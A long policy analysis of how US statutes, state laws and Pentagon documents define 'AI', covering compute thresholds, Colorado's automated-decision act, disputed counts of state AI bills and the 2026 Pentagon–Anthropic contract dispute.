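The Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* accepts that the definition suited the 2020 act, but argues that it is both too narrow and too broad for regulation. The definition covers generative AI only if read loosely, and that reading also covers software that few people would call AI.

The institute has three doubts about whether the definition fits chatbots. Producing text counts as making "predictions" only in the sense that the model predicts the next word. The phrase "virtual environment" suggests a simulation, so it is an odd name for a chat box. And the "human-defined objectives" might be the user's prompt or the measure of error the developer chose for training.

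None of these doubts seems serious enough to exclude a chatbot. Language models work by prediction. The environment can be real or virtual, and a chatbot influences a real one when its answer leads someone to take the wrong medicine. People define both the prompt and the measure of error, so the objectives are human-defined whichever of the two is meant. The OECD later added "implicit" objectives to its definition to remove this doubt, but Congress has not followed. Biden's order treated generative AI as a kind of AI under the 2020 definition, which shows that the officials who used the definition thought it covered generative AI, although a court could disagree.

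The complaint that the definition is too broad is stronger. The institute's examples include search engines, video games that generate their own landscapes, and the "frequently bought together" lists in online shops. Those lists plainly make recommendations, so they fit the definition easily. This undercuts the institute's claim that the definition is broad because it had to accommodate chatbots. It was already this broad in 2020, when it clearly covered the credit score.

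The institute would prefer an older, five-part definition from a 2019 defence law. It admits that the older definition mentions machine learning, which can include simple linear regression, so the credit score would probably still count as AI. A Senate bill to label AI output used the older definition, but the institute has the same worry under either one. If the law requires a label on every image filter, it fears, people will learn to ignore the labels, as they have with the chemical warnings that California requires under Proposition 65.

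The four test systems therefore support the criticism that the definition is too broad, but mostly not the criticism that it is too narrow. How much the breadth matters depends on how a law uses the definition, and so far the federal government has used it mainly to instruct its own agencies.

### California and New York: a smaller object

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both concern catastrophes in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

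SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, defines the models it covers in three steps. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" is much like the OECD's revised wording, which would cover a credit score. A "foundation model" is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. The current New York text, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), is nearly identical.

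By the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with a trillion weights crosses the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The first three test systems fall far below it. The chess engine isn't trained. If a lender fits 20 weights to a million past loans, one pass through the records takes about 10^8 operations and a hundred passes take 10^10, which is too few by a factor of 10^16. A face-recognition network trained on ten million photographs, twenty times each, at 5 × 10^10 operations a time, needs about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold.

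These systems would fall outside both laws even if they were trained with more computation, because each does a single task and so isn't a foundation model. Excluding them is right for laws about catastrophes, and legislators did it without having to decide whether logistic regression is AI. Whether the laws cover a chatbot depends on the model it runs on, and they don't cover one that runs on a small model.

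Each law also has a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats this as a condition of being covered, but the New York text also covers smaller developers. Under the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the amendment that created that text, any frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and register with the state. The main penalty clause applies only to large developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

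SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

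People still read the chatbot sense of "AI" into the law despite this narrow definition. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on American AI rules, describes the RAISE Act as a law about chatbots, but the Act applies to any sufficiently large general model, including one without a chat window.

### What a compute threshold misses

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Biden's order, which required developers to report on models above it. CSIS finds that it remained the reference point for most state bills after the order was revoked. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between the European threshold of 10^25 and the American one. Developers rarely publish the figures behind such estimates, so the true count was probably higher.

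Computation is only a proxy for danger, and distillation is one reason it is imperfect. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Most of the small model's ability comes from computation that went into the large one, but only the small model's own training counts toward the threshold. Training a distilled model with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eightieth of the threshold.

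New York's original RAISE text, which Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, probably prompted the distillation clause. It also thinks legislators dropped the clause because they realised that some other technique could produce small, powerful models just as well.

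The cost tests also made a model's coverage depend on the price of chips. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so the compute and cost conditions cover much the same models. If the price of chips halves, the same training costs $69 million and the model falls outside the law, though it is no less dangerous. At the original price, the distilled model above would cost under $2 million, so even the distillation clause would not have covered it.

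Both laws account for one change in training methods, because they count the computation used for reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the training after a model has learned to predict text. But a company that retrains another firm's frontier model with little computation, perhaps removing its safeguards, seems to fall outside both laws, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. Neither law counts computation at the time of use, although a model that reasons for longer before it answers can do harder things with the same training.

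Specialised models fall outside as well. Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because such models could be dangerous at a far smaller size. SB 53 has no such lower threshold, which is a little surprising because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 partly on the ground that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047 and much lighter duties.

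An obvious alternative to counting operations is to test what a model can do. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is to be identified by its performance on cybersecurity benchmarks. The order doesn't define the term but gave agencies until 1 August to do so, and the benchmarking process is classified. Such a test can measure danger more closely than a count of operations, but a developer can't run it in advance, and outsiders can't check the result. Because the order's review of new models is voluntary, an unpublished threshold is easier to accept there than in a law with fines. Counting operations is still more practical for a state that wants to tell companies beforehand whether they are covered, provided somebody revises the threshold. New York's oversight office must recommend any needed updates to the state's law in its annual reports, beginning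 in 2028.

### Colorado: filtering by decision

Colorado's legislature was concerned with discrimination, for which the size of a model is irrelevant. Its AI Act of 2024 defined an "artificial intelligence system" in nearly the same words as the European Union's AI Act, but its main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to give them a job or a loan.

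In *Defining “AI”*, a set of slides for the state's AI task force, University of Colorado law professor Margot Kaminski explained why a legislature might do this deliberately. She said that the right definition depends on which harms a law addresses, and that the definition is often broad while other parts of the law do the "gatekeeping". Legal definitions also differ from technical ones on purpose, so that they still work when the technology changes. By her account, lawmakers had typically pictured an automated decision-maker, and generative AI threw them "for a loop", especially in Europe.

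This account fits both SB 53 and Colorado's act. Both laws define AI broadly enough to cover credit scoring, then exclude most systems at a later stage, California's by size and Colorado's by use. As in the EU, the broad definition therefore does little harm, which answers part of the Technology Policy Institute's complaint.

Colorado replaced the 2024 act before anyone could see how this would work. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to take effect on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, told CBS News that the old one "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The definition of AI doesn't seem to have prompted the change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and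 Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to worries about overregulation, and the new law drops procedural duties such as impact assessments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also drops AI as the thing regulated. It covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. This definition doesn't depend on learning or inference, so the dispute about logistic regression that the European guidelines created can't arise. The bill excludes calculators, databases and spam filters, among other things, and 葉 reports that it also excludes certain natural-language tools.

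| | Federal definition, 2020 | Frontier model, California and New York | Colorado, 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | AI | No | High-risk when used for lending | Covered if it materially influences a loan decision |
| Face recognition | AI | No | High-risk only if used for a consequential decision | Covered only if it materially influences one |
| Chess engine | AI on the looser reading | No | Arguably an AI system, but not high-risk | No, because it makes no decisions about people |
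| Chatbot | AI | If its model took more than 10^26 operations | High-risk only if used for a consequential decision | Covered only if it materially influences one, and some language tools are exempt |

The argument is now about the word "materially". An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares this test with California's separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day and apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement. If a loan officer understands a credit score, weighs it against the rest of the file and can overrule it, the score falls outside California's rules. Colorado's law probably covers it, and a refused applicant can ask for an explanation and a human review.

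Businesses are contesting the reach of Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to a presumption of material influence in the attorney general's draft rules and asked for at least a year to comply (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

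## The claim that US states proposed 1,000 AI bills

The state laws described so far came from a much larger set of proposals. In the spring of 2025, people who wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI regulation, meaning override it with federal law, began citing a figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills that year. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and the figure made the moratorium look urgent.

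The figure was accurate as a count of bills with some connection to AI, but at most a third of those bills tried to restrict AI companies.

### Where the number came from

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers, keeps a public list of AI bills. By June 2025, the list included more than 1,000 bills and at least 75 adopted measures, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, gives 1,208 bills for all of 2025, up from 635 in 2024.

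MultiState says it defines "AI-related" broadly and combines the views of many clients who care about bills for different reasons. The list therefore includes bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, bills that set up study committees, and budget items that pay for teaching people to use AI. It also includes "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of AI from state restrictions.

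The NCSL list is just as mixed. In *The State of State AI*, a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 1,033 of the list's bills by subject. Health accounted for 13.3%, government use for 12.5%, education for 10.6% and private-sector use for 10.5%. They also sorted 980 bills by effect, and 295 (30%) would impose an obligation on industry.

Advocates of pre-emption quickly adopted the number. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, calculated that it meant almost eight new bills a day. They used it fairly carefully, noting that the "vast majority" were state bills, so some were federal. They also praised several kinds of bills, including the studies and the right-to-compute bills.

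Others dropped the qualifications. In May, the law firm Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) referred to "more than 1,000 pending AI bills" that the moratorium would pre-empt. In July, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) called them "AI regulatory bills". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, referred to 1,000 proposed "AI laws", though it added that only some would impose significant costs on companies in other states. By March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was citing 1,200 bills and complaining that fifty states were going in fifty directions.

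### From 1,000 bills to a few dozen

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that the count was "grouping a ton of different things together". In *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* he asked whether anyone had checked. He then did it himself, by looking through the bills and reviewing other people's analyses. Roughly 40% did not seem to be about AI. Of those that were, roughly 90% put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some would have helped the industry. He added that about 80% of state bills never become law. Applied in turn to 1,000 bills, his percentages give:

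1,000 × 0.6 = 600 bills that are about AI

600 × 0.1 = 60 bills with specific requirements for developers

60 × 0.2 = 12 laws

Adler said he would be surprised if more than 40 or so bills a year mattered for frontier development. At the same pass rate, eight of 40 bills would become law.

These are all round numbers, and the first depends on a judgement about what counts as AI. MultiState counts bills on facial recognition, which is AI in the broad sense, but someone who takes "AI" to mean chatbots would leave them out.

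The end of the calculation is easier to check because MultiState has categorized the laws that passed. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 136 laws as of November, out of 1,136 bills. Of the 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 regulated only the public sector, and 26 contained no mandates. The other 26 put mandates on private companies, and MultiState classed ten of those as applying to developers. Adler's percentages, applied to the same 1,136 bills, would predict about 14, which is close for such a rough method.

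Dean Ball, who worked on technology policy in Trump's White House and thinks the state bills are a real problem, reached much the same conclusion. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* he called the figure of 1,000 factually accurate but counted only "several dozen" substantive bills, which he said was still a lot of potential regulation.

Loose use of the word "AI" accounts for less than half of the exaggeration. Adler first removes 400 bills that were counted because trackers use the word loosely. He then removes 540 that do concern AI but don't regulate its developers, so the larger error was assuming that an "AI bill" restricts AI companies.

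### Why the trackers disagree

*Debunking The Deregulators* (2025), by Winters and Weiland of the Consumer Federation of America, criticized the figure differently, by comparing the largest kind of count with the smallest. A Vanderbilt University database listed 1,065 bills, of which governors had signed 219. A tracker run by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 56, of which six had passed.

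| Tracker | Bills in 2025 | Passed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | Anything AI-related, broadly defined |
| Vanderbilt | 1,065 | 219 by August | Every state AI bill active that year |
| NCSL | 1,033 | At least 75 by June | AI-related bills |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20, nine of them awaiting a governor | Bills that could affect private-sector AI |
| IAPP | 56 | 6 by July | General AI rules for private organisations |

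Most of the spread comes from the last column. Gluck and colleagues left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and housing. The IAPP leaves out more. Its *US State AI Legislation* explains that the tracker follows rules that apply across sectors, so it omits bills about one industry, such as limits on health insurers that use AI to deny claims. Those bills also regulate the use of AI, so 56 is too low as a count of AI regulation, while 1,000 is too high.

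Adler's 60 bills have requirements for developers. The 295 bills with industry obligations also include rules for deployers, such as hospitals, employers and landlords that use AI in their business. Many of the 295 therefore apply to a hospital chain but not to a company that trains models.

Smaller differences come from how bills are counted. New York legislators often introduce two companion bills to pass one law, and MultiState counts them as two when introduced and one when passed. That lowers MultiState's pass rate, but it can explain only part of the gap between its 145 laws and Vanderbilt's 219.

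Counting laws instead of bills avoids some of these problems. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Family Studies, reviews 276 state laws passed from 2023 to 2025. They come mainly from the NCSL and MultiState lists and exclude laws on automated vehicles. Only 33 (12%) specifically regulated developers or deployers, and those came from 12 states. Another 43 were budget measures, some of which funded work such as wildfire forecasting and invasive species control. Hayden doesn't oppose pre-emption altogether, but he finds that the states share similar concerns and are not each taking a different approach.

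Winters and Weiland also argue, less convincingly, that 1,000 bills are only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 that states consider in a year. That percentage is a poor measure of the burden, since one law can affect a whole industry.

### The better case for pre-emption

The best argument for pre-emption is that a single state's law can change an AI product for everybody, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state. This argument holds even if states propose few bills. Frazier and Thierer's main example was California's vetoed frontier bill, SB 1047. They argued that it would in effect have set rules for the whole country because many of the leading developers are in California. They also feared that several states would demand separate audits, each on its own terms. This has begun to look less hypothetical since Illinois passed a frontier law in 2026 that adds an independent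 audit to requirements taken from California and New York.

Ball's example is a 2025 Illinois law that bars companies from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy to include services designed to improve someone's mental health, so Ball asks what a chatbot should do when a lonely user wants help feeling better. A developer could refuse such requests in Illinois or everywhere, and either way one legislature would have changed how a general-purpose product behaves.

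Conflicting definitions are a problem in themselves. Gluck and colleagues found that states disagreed most about chatbots. Maine's law covers any software that "simulates human conversation and interaction". New York's law on AI companions covers only those with further features, such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. An ordinary customer-service bot would probably count in Maine but not in New York. Ball thinks a Nevada law on mental health defines AI so broadly that it could make it harder to sell older machine learning tools that detect dementia or epilepsy.

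A company can often comply with differing laws by following the strictest one, but it still has to pay lawyers to work out which law is strictest. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that it was hard to imagine working out how to comply with 50 different sets of rules.

So far, states have produced nowhere near 50 sets of rules. The three frontier laws closely resemble each other, and Adler asked critics to name the laws that contradict each other instead of implying a conflict from the number of bills. The concern is still a reasonable argument for a national standard on developing models. But it does not justify barring states from regulating the software that sets rents or scores borrowers, as the moratorium would also have done.

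### What the moratorium covered

The House version barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* gives the bill's definitions. The bill used the 2020 federal definition of AI. An AI system was any hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was "any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics", or AI, that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to materially influence or replace a human decision.

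The credit score fits this definition almost word for word. Face recognition also fits if someone acts on the match. The chatbot is an AI system, and so is the chess engine on the looser reading of the 2020 definition, though no state was trying to regulate chess engines.

Critics focused on the third term. Tech Policy Press' *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* argued that it was broad enough to make the other two mostly irrelevant. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Protecting Consumers from AI Harms* said it seemed to include any process that uses a computer, and warned that states could lose the power to act against discriminatory mortgage lenders. Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) pointed out that the bill might also block child-safety laws for online services, which many Republicans support. American Economic Liberties Project's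 *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025) said the bill would shield the rent-software firm RealPage and the insurer UnitedHealth, neither of which most people would call an AI company.

Some of these fears were exaggerated. The House text had exceptions for generally applicable laws, measures that facilitate AI, and certain criminal provisions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). A general ban on lending discrimination would probably have survived, because it applies equally to human loan officers. A law aimed at the software itself, such as New York's 2025 law against programs that help landlords coordinate rents, would have been at greater risk.

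The same exceptions undermine Goodwin's claim that the moratorium would have stopped 1,000 bills. A bill that creates a study committee doesn't regulate AI, and many deepfake bills create crimes. The moratorium probably wouldn't have affected most of the 1,000 bills.

Supporters of the moratorium talked about a narrower set of systems than its text covered. Senator Ted Cruz said a patchwork of state laws would drive AI development abroad and lose the race to China. That argument concerns companies that build advanced models and doesn't obviously apply to a lender's logistic regression. But the breadth was probably deliberate. Frazier and Thierer had singled out laws against algorithmic discrimination, like Colorado's original act, as one of the two worst kinds, and a moratorium limited to frontier models would have missed them. The drafters explicitly included automated decision systems,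 so a careful reader could see what the bill covered. But Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the provision was there.

### Pre-emption since 2025

In June 2025 a Senate committee replaced the direct ban with a rule that states regulating AI would lose money from a $42 billion broadband programme. In a letter, 260 state lawmakers from both parties opposed the House provision, and the Senate dropped the moratorium before the bill passed in July. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

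Trump then signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband money. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state under the order or withholding funds. Informal pressure may have worked better. A Utah bill modelled on the frontier laws stalled after the White House told legislators in one sentence that it was "categorically opposed".

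The next proposal in Congress was narrower. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as pre-empting state laws "related to AI development", which is much closer to the argument about frontier developers than the 2025 wording. The draft would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a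 draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The counts kept rising, and the gap between trackers widened. The NCSL had counted over 800 bills for 2026 by 20 March, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). MultiState had counted 1,561 that month, nearly twice as many, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. More of the bills now concern AI in the chatbot sense. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that companion chatbots had become the most active subject, with more than 100 bills. Fourteen states had passed laws on them or something similar that year, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control.

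Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change, though the new Congress could still pass a federal standard.

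## Pentagon contracts: "AI services", autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

The US military has used AI in the broad sense for decades, and in 2024 it began using Claude, Anthropic's family of large language models. The military's strategies, contracts and weapons rules define AI in several ways, or not at all. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over how the military may use Claude. Much of the coverage presented this as a dispute about autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon regulates under a separate policy that applies whether or not a weapon contains AI.

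### Two definitions and an inventory

The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, making predictions and taking action. This is close to McCarthy's working definition of 1955 and equally subject to the AI effect. Guided missiles, for example, have recognised patterns and acted on them for decades, but few officers would have called them AI.

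Congress wrote a longer definition in the same year. Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 told the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI, and subsection (g) lists five things that the term includes:

- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action
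- a system whose design imitates human thought or behaviour, such as a neural network or a cognitive architecture (a software model of how the mind works)
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting

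The Technology Policy Institute prefers this definition to the 2020 one, but it is barely narrower, because a system has to fit only one item. The credit score probably fits as machine learning, and the chess engine fits as a system that plans towards a goal. Read literally, the first item even covers a sea mine that detects passing ships by sound, since a mine works in unpredictable conditions with no human oversight. Such a broad definition did little harm in a law about coordination. Section 238 also gave the secretary of defence a year to define AI for the whole department.

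The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in February 2022 that the Pentagon's inventory listed at least 685 AI projects, not including classified ones. The military uses GAO described were mostly analysing intelligence, improving uncrewed aircraft and ships, and recommending moves on the battlefield. In December 2023, GAO found that the department had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce and had not made anyone responsible for completing that work. As a result, the department could not assess its civilian AI staff or forecast how many it would need.

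The vagueness of "AI" is only part of the explanation, because secrecy alone would leave gaps in any inventory. But the vagueness does seem to contribute to the workforce problem. One employee may train a vision network, another may label its pictures, and a third may draft letters with a chatbot. All three work with AI, but a plan to recruit more people like the first would do little to recruit the others.

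### An order about "AI services"

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out a new AI strategy in a six-page memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wants an "AI-first" fighting force but never defines AI, so readers have to infer the meaning from the examples, chiefly seven "pace-setting projects".

Most of these concern quite different technology. Ender's Foundry is for simulations. Agent Network is for AI agents that help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to leading American models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Swarm Forge is a competition to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", which could mean almost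 anything. Its name suggests drones, but Hegseth never mentions them, and the word "swarm" appears nowhere else. His descriptions of the other two projects, on turning intelligence into weapons faster and on deterrence, don't mention AI.

In other passages "AI" clearly means frontier models. Hegseth wants the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. He also accepts that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means getting a model to do what people intend). He writes several times of "AI and autonomy", as if they were separate things.

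The shift in meaning matters most in a paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". Hegseth first discusses models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers to users' prompts, then says the department must use models free from "usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Usage policies are companies' rules, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, on what customers may not do with their models. So far he is evidently discussing LLMs, but he then orders officials to add "any lawful use" language, within 180 days, to any department contract to buy "AI services".

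If "AI services" means access to language models, the order fits the complaint that precedes it. Under either of the Pentagon's older definitions it covers far more. Imagine a company that licenses image-recognition software for clearing landmines and forbids its use for targeting, perhaps because it never tested the software for that. On the broad reading the company has to drop the restriction or lose the contract, though nobody had complained about it. A missile with similar software inside may escape the order entirely, because the Pentagon would be buying a missile and not a service. (Officials drafting a clause for civilian contracts later replaced "AI systems" with "large language models".)

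### Weapons defined by what they do

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to the definition quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further operator input once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons, which fall between the two, can choose targets themselves while a person watches and can stop them.

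None of these definitions mentions learning, inference or any other technique. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that the article dates to the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. It was therefore arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense long before large language models existed. Recognising a radar signal doesn't require machine learning, since a programmer can specify what the signal looks like. Conversely, a drone may use a sophisticated neural network and still be semi-autonomous. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, drones corrected their own flight paths after losing the radio link and used computer vision to pick out targets, but operators had selected the final target groups.

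| | 2018 strategy | Section 238(g) | "AI services" in the 2026 memo | Autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Arguably AI, since it makes predictions | Probably AI, as machine learning | Unclear | No |
| Face recognition | AI | AI | Probably | Only if a weapon uses it to choose and attack people unaided |
| Chess engine | AI | AI, as a system that plans | Unclear | No |
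| Chatbot | AI | AI | Yes | Only if it chooses targets and directs weapons at them |
| Harpy drone | Arguably AI | AI, since it works without oversight | Probably not, since it is a munition | Arguably yes |

Defining weapons by what they do is also difficult, because a weapon's category depends partly on how an army chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them as weapons that an operator only supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in practice. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 says that a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes, but some analysts think it attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to anyone.

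The directive allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, and every weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security reads the policy as meaning that the military doesn't currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon hasn't said so directly. The directive would permit such a weapon if it passed its reviews.

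The 2023 revision also requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. This requirement does not affect which weapons count as autonomous.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both phrases and most of the dates below come from the appeals court's later opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

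Hegseth's January memo put those prohibitions in conflict with department policy. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, although in the memo he had given officials until July to add the new language to contracts. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Amodei wrote publicly that day that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that partly autonomous weapons were vital and that fully autonomous ones might one day be needed for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. On surveillance, he objected that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

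The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted only to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a later post by Todd Blanche, the attorney general. He wrote that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if its sensitive systems are to rely on them, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

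The government went well beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

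Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two legal powers against it. In California, it argued that the government was punishing it for its views. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company said the principle affected every federal contractor whose opinions the government disliked. The California judge temporarily blocked the measures in late March. In August, she ruled for Anthropic after finding the government's record of its reasons "slim".

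The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which they traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the department obtains "vital AI technology" during the war with Iran. The two courts were reviewing separate designations, although the Congressional Research Service took this order to have undone the California injunction.

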